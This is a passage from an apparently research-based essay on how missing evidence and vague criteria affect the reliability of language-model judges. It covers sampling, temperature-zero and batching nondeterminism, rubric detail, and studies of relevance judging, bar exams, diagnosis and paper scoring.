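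The judge that reports the mean has no retest noise, however little evidence it has. When evidence is scarce, its scores bunch around 60. They also track merit less well, which no scoring method can prevent. With one item, the correlation with merit cannot exceed 0.45. In this model, therefore, scarce evidence always reduces validity, but it increases retest noise only if the judge samples its guesses.

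Sampling also makes each score less accurate. A guess drawn from the posterior has two equally large sources of error, the uncertainty about merit and the random draw, so its mean squared error is double that of the best estimate. With one item, the sampling judge has a root-mean-square error of 12.6 points, compared with 10 for a judge that ignored the evidence and gave everybody 60. Averaging many runs of the sampling judge would bring its score back to the best estimate.

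The retest noise is at least informative, because its size matches the uncertainty about a candidate's merit. A user who reran the sampling judge on one candidate would see scores spread by 8.9 points with one item and 4.5 with sixteen. The other judge would return the same score every time, so the user could not tell from reruns that a score was based on a single item.

The weakness of both judges would show if each candidate sent in a second file with different items of the same quality. The best estimates from the two files correlate at only 0.20 with one item per file, 0.50 with four and 0.80 with sixteen. The judge that reports the mean always gives the same file the same score, but its scores for a candidate's two files can agree only as closely as the evidence allows.

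In the model, losing an item also has a larger effect when there are fewer others. Going from two items to one raises the sampling judge's retest deviation from 8.2 points to 8.9, while going from seventeen to sixteen raises it by only 0.1. This assumes that the items are interchangeable, which isn't always true, since another reference can't replace a missing forklift licence.

### How a pass mark changes the effect

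Most users want a decision as well as a score, and a pass mark can enlarge the effect of missing evidence or reverse it. Suppose the best estimate of a candidate's merit is 70 and the pass mark is 60. With one item of evidence, the pass mark is 1.1 standard deviations below the estimate, so the sampling judge fails the candidate in 13.2% of runs, and two runs disagree 23% of the time (2 × 0.132 × 0.868). With sixteen items, the pass mark is 2.2 standard deviations below the estimate, so the candidate fails in 1.3% of runs, and two runs disagree 2.5% of the time. The extra evidence halves the retest noise but reduces disagreement about the verdict by a factor of nine.

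Sparse evidence also keeps estimates near the average of the pool, because a judge with little to go on has good reason to suspect that an impressive item is partly luck. The comparison above hides this effect by holding the estimate at 70. To reach that estimate, a candidate would need to average 72.5 across sixteen items, or score 110 on a single item.

A more realistic comparison therefore keeps the quality of the evidence the same and varies the amount, as the next table does for a candidate whose items average 80.

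| | 1 item | 4 items | 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of merit | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Chance that two runs disagree, pass mark 60 | 44% | 14% | 0.03% |
| Chance that two runs disagree, pass mark 75 | 19% | 36% | 48% |

If the pass mark is 60, which is the pool's average, sparse evidence moves the estimate of the candidate's score towards the mark, and the verdict becomes close to a coin flip. If the pass mark is 75, sparse evidence moves the estimate away from the mark, so the candidate fails fairly consistently with one item. With sixteen items, the estimate is more accurate, but the verdict is less stable and almost random because the estimate is just above the mark.

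The reversal applies to individual candidates, but across the whole pool, the sampling judge's verdicts become more stable with more evidence at any pass mark. At a pass mark of 60, two runs give different verdicts on 44% of candidates with one item of evidence each, 33% with four and 20% with sixteen.

The judge that reports the mean never flips its verdicts, but they can be badly skewed. In this pool, 6.7% of candidates have merit above 75. The judge passes 4.7% of the pool when it sees sixteen items per candidate, 1.7% when it sees four, and about 0.04% when it sees one. Van Buuren describes the same problem in health statistics, where replacing each missing body mass index with the average for similar people leads researchers to underestimate how common obesity is. A judge that screens thin patient notes for an unusual condition in this way could miss nearly every case while giving the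 same verdicts each time. The same method would also treat two equally impressive applicants differently if one had a longer file. With a pass mark of 75, the candidate in the table fails when the judge sees four items and passes when it sees sixteen.

So far the judge has known the true average of the pool. A language model has to guess it, and may guess too high. If it guessed 75 when the true average was 60, its estimates would be too high by 15 × (1 − w), which is 12 points with one item and 3 with sixteen. Scarce evidence would then inflate marks without making them noisier. A similar mechanism might explain why Lin's models gave higher marks when they had neither criteria nor an official answer, although Lin removed criteria rather than evidence.

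### What temperature zero changes

Temperature is the setting that most directly controls whether a judge samples its guesses. Suppose one token in the model's reasoning about Ana decides between "licence" and "no licence", with probabilities 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model picks "licence" every time and gives her about 78.

Scoring at temperature 0 differs from reporting the mean. Ana's average score over many runs at temperature 1 would be 72, while temperature 0 gives her the score for the more likely value of the missing fact. In the model of merit, the posterior is symmetrical, so its most probable value is also its mean. The two differ when the missing fact is a yes or a no. Messing also notes that a model that reasons at length at temperature 0 can become locked into an early choice that doesn't reflect the broader distribution of its answers.

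Setting the temperature to 0 therefore hides the uncertainty without removing it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, are consistent with this. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from differences between runs. At 0.2, the total noise was about the same, but most of it came from differences between questions. The models answered each question more consistently at the lower temperature, including the questions they got wrong.

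Reruns can still differ at temperature 0. According to Anthropic's reference, results from models that accept the setting "will not be fully deterministic". Batching changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰. It returns 0 because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

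Repetition alone doesn't change the order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. The results changed with batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, so the user can't see or control it.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tested how close two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which one a model picks. Across 32,640 token choices by a small open model, processing a request in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed 62, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart, so the top token was at most about 5% likelier than the second. The same model had 320 changes in as many choices with a coarser number format, and none with a finer one.

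Even rare changes add up over a long answer. At a rate of 0.19% per token, a 300-token answer has about a 43% chance of at least one change, and every token after a change builds on different text. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Most of these differences are probably harmless changes of wording, but some occur where the model is choosing how to fill in missing information.

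Missing information could make these changes more frequent by leaving a judge's options more evenly balanced. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four open models repeatedly in changing batches and recorded token probabilities instead of the chosen text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. A verdict that the evidence clearly supports should therefore be less affected by this noise than an uncertain one. Neither study varied how much evidence the model had, so the link to missing information is an inference.

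The effect is also likely to be narrow. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a difference of 0.85 between raw scores. Even with the coarser number format, 99.9% of the shifts caused by batching were no larger than 0.375. If the choice depended on a single token, Ana's missing licence would almost never cause a flip at temperature 0, but missing information that left the odds at 50 to 50 could.

Users of some leading models cannot choose temperature 0. OpenAI tells programmers to remove the setting whenever a model's reasoning is switched on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off. Anthropic also tells them to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2, which always has reasoning available and decides when to use it. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, permits only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting for an earlier version, according to its page *Claude Fable 5*. Users should therefore expect these models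 to sample their reasoning, including how they fill in missing information. The scores need not be noisy, because a model that considers both possibilities for Ana's licence and settles on a mark in between could give nearly the same score each time, even if it words its reasoning differently on every run.

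## How detailed criteria steady a judgement

If missing information makes scores noisier, more detailed criteria should make them steadier, because the judge has fewer standards to choose from. The CV study could not test this, but other researchers have varied the criteria while keeping the evidence the same. Some compared scores across wordings of a prompt, some across models, and some across repeated runs of a single model. More detailed criteria usually reduced disagreement between wordings and between models, but often did little to reduce it between repeated runs.

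### Ten wordings of the same task

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) suspected that models look sensitive to wording partly because researchers test them with bare prompts. They assembled ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of seven tasks. For film reviews, the instruction prompts included an instruction to determine the sentiment and a list of the possible labels, negative and positive, both of which the minimal prompts left out. In the multiple-choice tasks, even the minimal prompts included the answer options, so they lacked only a clear instruction.

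The five open models had 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. All ran at temperature 0, so differences in accuracy came from the wording.

On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy varied across the ten wordings by 20–30% on average with minimal prompts and by only 2–3% with instruction prompts. The instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so they mainly made results more predictable. Individual answers can still change when accuracy doesn't. Two wordings that each produce 70% correct answers could produce different answers to as many as 60% of the questions if the errors fall on different questions.

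Part of the noise under minimal prompts came from how researchers read off the answer. They often compare the probabilities the model gives each label as its next token and take the most probable label. With minimal prompts, Pecher and colleagues found label probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model would almost certainly have written something other than a label, so the recorded answer depended on which of several tiny probabilities happened to be largest. Instructions often raised these probabilities, and prompts with higher label probabilities tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.757 for this model.

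Minimal prompts also seem to impair a model's processing before it produces an answer. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct label from the models' internal activations. For multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate when the models had read a minimal prompt.

One exception was AG News, a set of news stories to sort into four topics, where instruction prompts gave lower accuracy than minimal ones for all the models. The same happened with LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B on all three text-classification tasks. In several of these cases, results also varied more across wordings. Most involved base versions, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models may handle longer instructions badly.

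Worked examples helped more consistently than instructions. Adding two labelled examples per category gave the largest gains in accuracy and the largest reductions in spread across the models and tasks, especially in instruction-tuned versions. An example shows the task, the form of the answer and part of the standard at once. Adding examples to the instruction prompts also helped, so the instructions alone had not removed all the sensitivity.

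These results come from an extreme case, in which the underspecified prompts gave no instruction at all. Even "score this applicant from 0 to 100" is more explicit than that, so an employer who adds detail to it would probably see a smaller gain than the tenfold one on the multiple-choice tasks.

### Detail improves consistency more than precision

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, started from prompts that already named a quality to score, and then made the instructions more detailed. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a hidden quality, θ, for each item from the scores it receives. In their version, the chance that an item gets a score of k or higher under wording p is

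P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−αₚ(θ − βₚₖ)))

An item's quality, θ, is the same under every wording. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which an item has an even chance of scoring k or more, so a harsher wording has higher values of β. The slope αₚ describes how sharply the wording separates items above that threshold from items below it. Seven judges scored every item at temperature 0 with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

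Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the model. The first is prompt consistency (C_V). For each wording, they group the items by score, calculate the variance of θ within each group, and average these variances. C_V is the standard deviation of the four wordings' averages divided by their mean. If the averages were 0.30, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.30, C_V would be 0.024 ÷ 0.30, or 0.08. Lower values are better, and Choi and colleagues accept anything below 0.1. However, if one wording raised every score by exactly one point, the groups would stay the same and C_V would not change, even though many more candidates could reach a pass mark.

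The second measure, marginal reliability, is a share of signal like the reliability figures for the three warehouse candidates:

ρ = variance of the estimated qualities ÷ (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

By convention, 0.7 or more is acceptable.

Choi and colleagues used TopicalChat, a set of chatbot replies that judges score for understandability, naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, to test the effect of detail. The table shows three large improvements, three declines, and the average for six of the judges.

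| Judge and quality scored | C_V, original prompt | C_V, detailed prompt | ρ, original prompt | ρ, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, engagingness | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, naturalness | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, groundedness | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, groundedness | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B, understandability | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
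| Llama-4-Scout, naturalness | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Average, six judges and five qualities | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

C_V fell in 22 of the 30 combinations behind the averages, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. Each C_V is calculated from only four wordings, so it is uncertain by roughly 40% of its value. Some of the individual changes are probably due to chance, but the overall fall is clearer. Detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to typing errors and synonyms, but did not help them tell good replies from bad ones more precisely.

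Asking for written reasoning on top of the detailed instructions had mixed effects. GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness fell to 0.01, while GPT-4o-mini's rose for all five qualities, including from 0.21 to 0.47 for naturalness.

Changing a different part of the criteria, the scale, improved marginal reliability. When Choi and colleagues replaced the original three-point scale for naturalness, coherence and engagingness with a five-point one, the range of ρ rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. With only three marks, a judge has to give the same score to replies of quite different quality, however clear its instructions are. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

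### Search queries with and without a stated need

Different models can also interpret the same criteria differently. This problem arises in testing search engines, where someone has to decide which documents are relevant to each query. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of such tests, human judges traditionally receive a "topic" with three parts. The title is the query, the description explains what the searcher has in mind, and the narrative often sets out which documents count as relevant and which do not. Queries from real search logs have no description or narrative.

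In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write the missing parts. Four open models then judged the same documents using different parts of the topic. The table shows the results for two collections of logged queries, from 2019 and 2020. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa multiplied by 100; Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges.

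| Criteria | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Called relevant, 2019 | Called relevant, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 38.9 | 43.0 | 71% | 63% |
| Query and description | 42.4 | 46.1 | 66% | 58% |
| Query and narrative | 44.3 | 46.7 | 60% | 52% |
| All three | 43.2 | 48.5 | 60% | 51% |
| Human judges | | | 44% | 32% |

The models were lenient when they had only the query. A short query can have many meanings, and a judge that accepts any document matching one of them will accept a lot of documents. With a narrative, the judge has grounds to reject some of them. Lin's models were similarly lenient when they graded exams without a standard. Full topics reduced the leniency here, but the models still accepted far more documents than people did.

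The change in leniency also affects how to read the rise in kappa, because judges who accept 71% of documents often agree by chance. If these kappas treat each verdict as either relevant or not relevant, two judges gave the same verdict on about 75% of the 2019 documents with the query alone and 73% with the full topic, and on about 74% of the 2020 documents in both cases. On that assumption, the judges agreed no more often with fuller criteria, but their agreement was more informative because less of it came from both judges tending to accept documents.

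### Criteria written by a model

An employer with a one-line instruction could use Keller and colleagues' method to have a model expand it into a full set of criteria. Whether this helps depends on the information available to the model.

An older TREC collection, Robust04, has descriptions and narratives written by people, so they can be compared directly with model-written ones. With the human-written topics, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with human judges at a kappa of 0.56. With topics it had written from the query alone, kappa was 0.31. When it was also given examples of relevant and irrelevant documents before writing the topics, kappa was between 0.42 and 0.44. The gap was smaller for another model, Qwen3-Next, which had a kappa of 0.56 with its best model-written topics and 0.60 with the human-written ones.

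For the 2019 queries, which had no human-written topics, expanding the query without any examples lowered gpt-oss-120b's kappa with human judges from 0.41 to 0.37, although its average error also fell. For the 2020 queries, kappa barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40. Adding just one relevant and one irrelevant document as examples raised kappa to 0.46 for 2019 and 0.45 for 2020.

If a model writes a narrative from the query alone, it has to guess what the searcher wanted. Every judge then receives the same guess, so their agreement can rise even if the guess is wrong. Example documents that a person has sorted add information about the standard for relevance that the query lacks. The examples need the query too, since topics written only from irrelevant documents gave a kappa of 0.09 at best.

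For a job description, the equivalent would be a few past applications with the employer's verdict on each. Without them, a model can expand "score this applicant for a management job" into a longer, more precise instruction, but it cannot determine which kind of manager the employer wants.

### Bar examination essays without the rules or the answer

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) used unusually full criteria. The judges graded essays from a mock Thai bar examination on a scale of 0 to 10, using the official grading regulation and a model answer for each question. The regulation defines eight tiers based on both whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. Three large commercial models graded the same 15 answers at temperature 0, first with all the criteria and then with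 one part removed.

| Judges and criteria | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Three models, full criteria | 0.77 |
| Three models, no grading regulation | 0.57 |
| Three models, no model answer | 0.47 |
| Three human examiners, full criteria | 0.36 |

Agreement between the models fell whichever part was missing. The figures are imprecise because they come from 15 answers to only three questions. The 95% interval for 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91, so some of the fall from 0.77 to 0.57 may be due to chance. One model, GPT-5.4 Pro, also gave scores 0.87 points higher on average without the regulation.

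Removing the model answer did more harm than removing the regulation. Without it, each language model had to work out the law before it could grade an answer. The fall to 0.47 therefore reflects disagreement about both what the correct answer was and how many marks an answer deserved. Removing a reference answer is likely to cause both kinds of disagreement whenever it supplies facts as well as a grading standard.

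### Reruns of a single model

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a similar removal experiment but compared each model's own scores across repeated runs. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-70B scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 5, with sampling switched on. The full prompt contained a reference answer, the quality to assess and a description of each score. These are the results for BIGGEN-Bench, a set of varied tasks with handwritten criteria.

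| Supplied to the judge | GPT-4o: alpha across reruns | GPT-4o: correlation with people | LLaMA: alpha across reruns | LLaMA: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.909 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.824 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.758 | 0.346 |

Removing both aids made GPT-4o only slightly less consistent, but its scores matched people's much less closely. LLaMA's consistency fell a little more, and the correlation between its scores and people's nearly halved.

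On a second set, EvalBiasBench, which includes answers designed to exploit judges' biases, removing both the criteria and the reference answer did lower GPT-4o's alpha, from 0.865 to 0.811. In the table, the models wrote feedback before giving a score. When GPT-4o gave only a score, removing the criteria on BIGGEN-Bench lowered its alpha from 0.912 to 0.818. One possible explanation is that a model works out much the same standard each time it writes feedback. But on EvalBiasBench, GPT-4o's scores without feedback were just as consistent when the criteria were missing, though removing the reference answer lowered alpha from 0.855 to 0.647.

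Yamauchi and colleagues and Akarajaradwong and colleagues report alphas that measure different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether criteria matter for consistency. Without a standard, two models may each use a different default, and rerunning either model would not reveal the difference. Written criteria replace both defaults with a common standard, so they should reduce disagreement between models more than variation between reruns. In the variance formula from generalizability theory, they would shrink the item × model term and leave the replication term mostly unchanged.

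That explanation is an inference from two experiments with different models, tasks and scales. To test it directly, researchers would need to run several models repeatedly on the same items, with and without the criteria, and split the variance for each condition.

### Agreeing on the wrong standard

Criteria can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose Ana deserves 80 for experience and 60 for qualifications, Ben deserves 60 and 80, and only experience affects how well they would run the warehouse. With vague criteria, three models might give experience a weight of 30%, 50% and 80%. The first scores Ben higher, by 74 to 66, the second gives both 70, and the third scores Ana higher, by 76 to 64. If the employer then adds a rule that qualifications count for 80%, all three models give Ben 76 and Ana 64. They now agree on Ben, although Ana would run the warehouse better.

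Judges can share a mistaken standard without any explicit rule. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. It reports agreement as the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality scored | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
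| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

For the first two qualities, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but much less well with the people. Something other than the human standard was making the models' scores agree. For task quality, where a judge can check an answer against definite requirements, agreement between models and people was 88% of the agreement among people, compared with 58% and 66% for the first two. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining several judges moved the result towards what the judges had in common rather than towards the human ratings.

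Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary how detailed the criteria were, so their results don't establish that more detailed criteria would have closed the gap. The results do show that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness when the quality being judged is hard to check.

In the bar examination, the models agreed on a question that the criteria leave open. In three of the 15 answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing a section of the law that the model answer treats as decisive. Under the regulation, a correct answer scores 0–1 if its reasoning is unusable and 7–8 if its reasoning is good, but there is no rule about a missing citation. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. On the remaining 12 answers, the three examiners agreed nearly as well as the three models, with an alpha of 0.73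 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. This gap in the regulation therefore explains most of the difference in agreement between the human and model panels.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then gave the same answers to 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged at least 5, which the study counts as siding with the majority of examiners. Three models fell between the majority and the strict examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.33, came near the strict examiner, and only on two of the three answers. The argument that gaps in the criteria cause noise depends on judges filling a gap in different ways, but most of these models filled it similarly.

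To say the models sided with the majority slightly overstates it, because many of the 22 gave middling scores. On one disputed answer, three of the largest models gave 5.5 or 6, marks for acceptable rather than good reasoning, while the two lenient examiners gave 7 and 8. But hardly any model took the strict view, which is also compatible with the regulation. If the examining authority intended the strict view, nearly all the models would be wrong, and their high agreement would make the error harder to notice. Choosing the model that best matches the examiners' average would not help, because two of the three examiners were lenient and a strict model would score poorly.

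### Detail that rules something out

Extra detail reduces noise when it rules out readings that would lead to different scores. In Ana's example, she has 80 for experience and 60 for qualifications. Before anything is added to the job description, we assume that every weight on experience from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The next table shows how different additions would change the spread of her score.

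| Addition to the job description | Possible weights on experience | Standard deviation of Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 5.8 points |
| A paragraph on how much the company values both skill and training | 0–100% | 5.8 points |
| "Experience counts for at least half" | 50–100% | 2.9 points |
| "Experience counts for 70%" | 70% | 0 points |

The longest addition is the only one that achieves nothing, because every weighting that was possible before is still possible after it.

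Several experiments fit this account. In Keller and colleagues' results, the narrative, which can say what to reject, reduced the share of documents called relevant more than the description did. Once the judges had the narrative, adding the description hardly changed that share, and for the 2019 queries it slightly lowered agreement. On Robust04, giving the topic-writing model up to four other phrasings of the same query did not improve its agreement with people, perhaps because rephrasing a query excludes very little.

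When Yamauchi and colleagues deleted parts of the scoring guide, they found that descriptions of the lowest and highest scores alone worked about as well as descriptions of all five. A judge can apparently infer the middle scores from descriptions of a 1 and a 5, at least on a scale this short. Pecher and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a published method that appends many meaningless placeholder tokens to the prompt. It often reduced accuracy, sometimes to below chance.

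The Thai regulation has eight tiers but doesn't settle its most disputed cases. One more sentence, saying whether a missing citation makes the reasoning unusable, would rule out either the strict reading or the lenient one. A longer description of the eight tiers would still allow both readings if it didn't answer that question.

Narrowing the possible responses can also exclude good ones. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, rewrote prompts for six kinds of writing and problem-solving task, adding technical terms and explicit directions. For instance, a request for a function to sort a list became a request for a particular sorting method. The standard deviation of the quality scores fell by 23% to 53%. Average quality rose on four of the tasks but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 in creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 on health questions. Xie and colleagues attribute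 the losses to the tighter constraints, which removed some unusual but very good responses along with the bad ones.

Criteria can fail in the same way, although this is only an analogy because the models in that study were producing text rather than judging it. If the warehouse's job description counts only years spent running a night shift, different models should agree on a score more easily. But they will also all mark down a candidate who spent ten years running a larger warehouse by day.

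## How complete evidence must be

Detailed criteria help a judge know what to look for, but they can't supply facts missing from the file. Several researchers have therefore removed evidence while keeping the criteria fixed. Judgements became less accurate when the missing facts bore directly on the conclusion, but sometimes hardly changed when they did not. Fewer studies checked whether judgements also became less consistent, and their results are mixed.

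### Cutting a passage short

Van Buuren had GPT-4o mini answer each of the 400 questions with five levels of evidence: the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of its characters, and no passage. The questions came from SQuAD, a public collection in which every answer is a phrase from the passage.

Statisticians who use multiple imputation measure the effect of gaps by the variance between results. Written answers have no variance, so van Buuren used entropy instead:

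H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer, and the sum covers every distinct answer. Entropy is 0 if ten runs all give the same answer and 2.3 if they give ten different ones. In one example, the model had to name the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the passage. Two of five runs answered "Celebration of Champions" and the other three runs each gave a different answer, so the entropy was 1.33. With the passage, every run correctly answered "golden anniversary", and the entropy was 0.

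Average entropy, a measure of how noisy the answers were, rose each time van Buuren cut the passage further, while accuracy fell. Entropy was about 81% lower with the whole passage than without it.

Van Buuren contrasts entropy with "confidence", meaning the share of runs that gave the most common answer, not a level of confidence stated by the model. This share fell much more slowly than accuracy. For 148 questions that the model answered consistently when given the passage but not without it, accuracy without the passage was 5%, but the most common answer made up 52% of runs on average. A user who saw half the runs agree might trust an answer that was almost certainly wrong.

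Still, two runs on these questions would agree at most 52% of the time, whereas with the passage they always agreed. The contrast is partly due to van Buuren choosing these questions for their high entropy without the passage. Across all 400 questions with half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and the share of the most common answer explained 19%, so neither would help a user much in judging whether a particular answer was right.

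Van Buuren suggests using the same method to score people. A model could estimate a child's development from a caregiver's incomplete report, and the spread of its estimates over many runs would indicate the uncertainty. Nobody has tested this, and the results for trivia carry over only in part. Removing the one phrase that a trivia answer depends on removes all the evidence for it, whereas an applicant's score draws on many facts and may barely change when one is missing. Entropy would also be a poor measure for scores because, unlike the standard deviation, it treats marks of 71 and 72 as no closer than 20 and 90.

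### Some missing facts matter much more than others

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed evidence by type instead of by length. They took 469 patient cases from three collections of medical test questions and sorted the facts in each into six categories. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, diagnosed every case first with all the facts and then with one category missing.

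Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging results. It fell by only about 7 points when either the symptoms or the physical examination was left out. Medical history and social history mattered less. But many cases had no social history, so its average effect may understate its importance in the cases that had one.

Test results probably matter so much because they separate diseases that share the same symptoms. Once a blood test has settled the diagnosis, a missing symptom doesn't change it. The number of empty fields would therefore be a poor guide to how much the missing information affects a diagnosis. The exact figures depend on the cases. A real patient's file has more repetition and irrelevant detail than a test question, which usually contains only facts that help with the answer.

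With all six categories missing, the model was right in about 16% of cases. When Wong and colleagues let a system built on the same model question a simulated patient, it was right in about 43% of cases after about nine questions per case. Much of the loss had come from the missing facts rather than from gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

These are measurements of accuracy, and Wong and colleagues do not report how often repeated diagnoses of the same masked case agreed. If masking led a model to always name the most common cause of a complaint, its accuracy would fall but its diagnoses would not vary more from run to run.

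### Valid output from poor evidence

Companies often pass one model's output to another, so a gap in the original evidence can affect several later steps. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, built a three-stage system of this kind. The first stage made a decision about a consumer's complaint against a financial company, the second audited the decision, and the third handled any problems. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed all three stages for 60 complaints. Rahman prepared four versions of the evidence for each complaint: the original, a condensed version, one with required items removed, and one with conflicting items added.

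The table shows how often the output had the format that the software needed.

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Condensed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Required items removed | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting items added | 79% | 88% | 63% |

The format was correct more often whenever the evidence was worse, although the increases when items were removed are small enough to be due to chance. Rahman doesn't explain the pattern. A company that monitored only the format would have concluded that condensing the evidence improved its system.

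Rahman also reports that "stage success" fell to zero in all nine combinations of stage and poor evidence. An output counted as successful if it had the right format and GLM-5.2 itself had marked the judgement as valid. The model did so in every correctly formatted output with the original evidence, and in none with poor evidence. Nobody compared its decisions with correct ones, so the zeros don't show that it judged badly. If the remaining evidence really was inadequate, the model was right to reject it.

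The audit stage recorded a problem with the evidence in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs for the poor versions. The escalation stage recovered from the problem in none of its 112, apparently because it had no way to obtain the missing facts. The study can't show whether poor evidence makes repeated judgements of the same version vary more, because each stage judged each version only once.

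### Abstracts and full papers

Researchers have tested whether models judge research papers better from the full text than from the abstract, as they would if longer documents always helped. The tests used the criteria of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, which rates work from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model scores for 58 articles with ratings that a British university department had already given them internally. Two versions of GPT-4o and one of Gemini scored each article 30 times from the title and abstract and 30 times from the full text. The average scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, and neither input was consistently better. Gemini also scored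 the original PDFs, the only version with both figures and references, but did no better with the PDFs. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' scores matched experts' more closely when the models were given only titles and abstracts than when they were given full texts. Titles and summaries also worked better than full texts for REF case studies, which describe the effects of research outside universities.

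The full text did raise the average scores, however. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, five times with each input. The average rose from 2.46 to 2.61 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

Langfeldt and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' reviews. GPT-4o sometimes treated details missing from an abstract as flaws in the research. One review, for example, included a request for more detail on the sample, the data coding and the checks on the findings, all of which the full article described. A department that scored some articles from abstracts and others from full texts would therefore disadvantage the first group.

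The extra text helped some topics more than others. In Thelwall's data, 29.7% of the articles that did relatively well on their abstracts mentioned patients, compared with 24.5% of those that did relatively well on their full texts. Studies of food, species and viruses gained more from the full text. Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so the comparison can't show which input gave fairer results. But at least one must have been biased, because they favoured different topics.

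Shorter evidence also had little effect on how similar GPT-4o's 30 reviews of the same article were. On a measure where 1 means identical content, similarity ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 for abstracts and from 0.92 to 0.97 for full texts. The scores could still vary more than the wording. Gemini scored extremely consistently with the longest input, the PDFs, where 95.2% of its scores were exactly 3. Because it gave nearly every article the same score, its scores were of little use for telling articles apart.

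There are at least two explanations for why abstracts do so well. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) suggests that an abstract contains the main findings and that further details may distract the model. Langfeldt and colleagues argue that the models are guessing quality from general patterns in the text instead of evaluating the research. If so, an abstract that is enough for guessing may still be too little for a proper evaluation.

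An abstract differs from a file with random gaps because its writers chose the facts they considered most important. The results for abstracts therefore don't imply that a CV missing an arbitrary half of someone's career would be enough.

### Relevance and length

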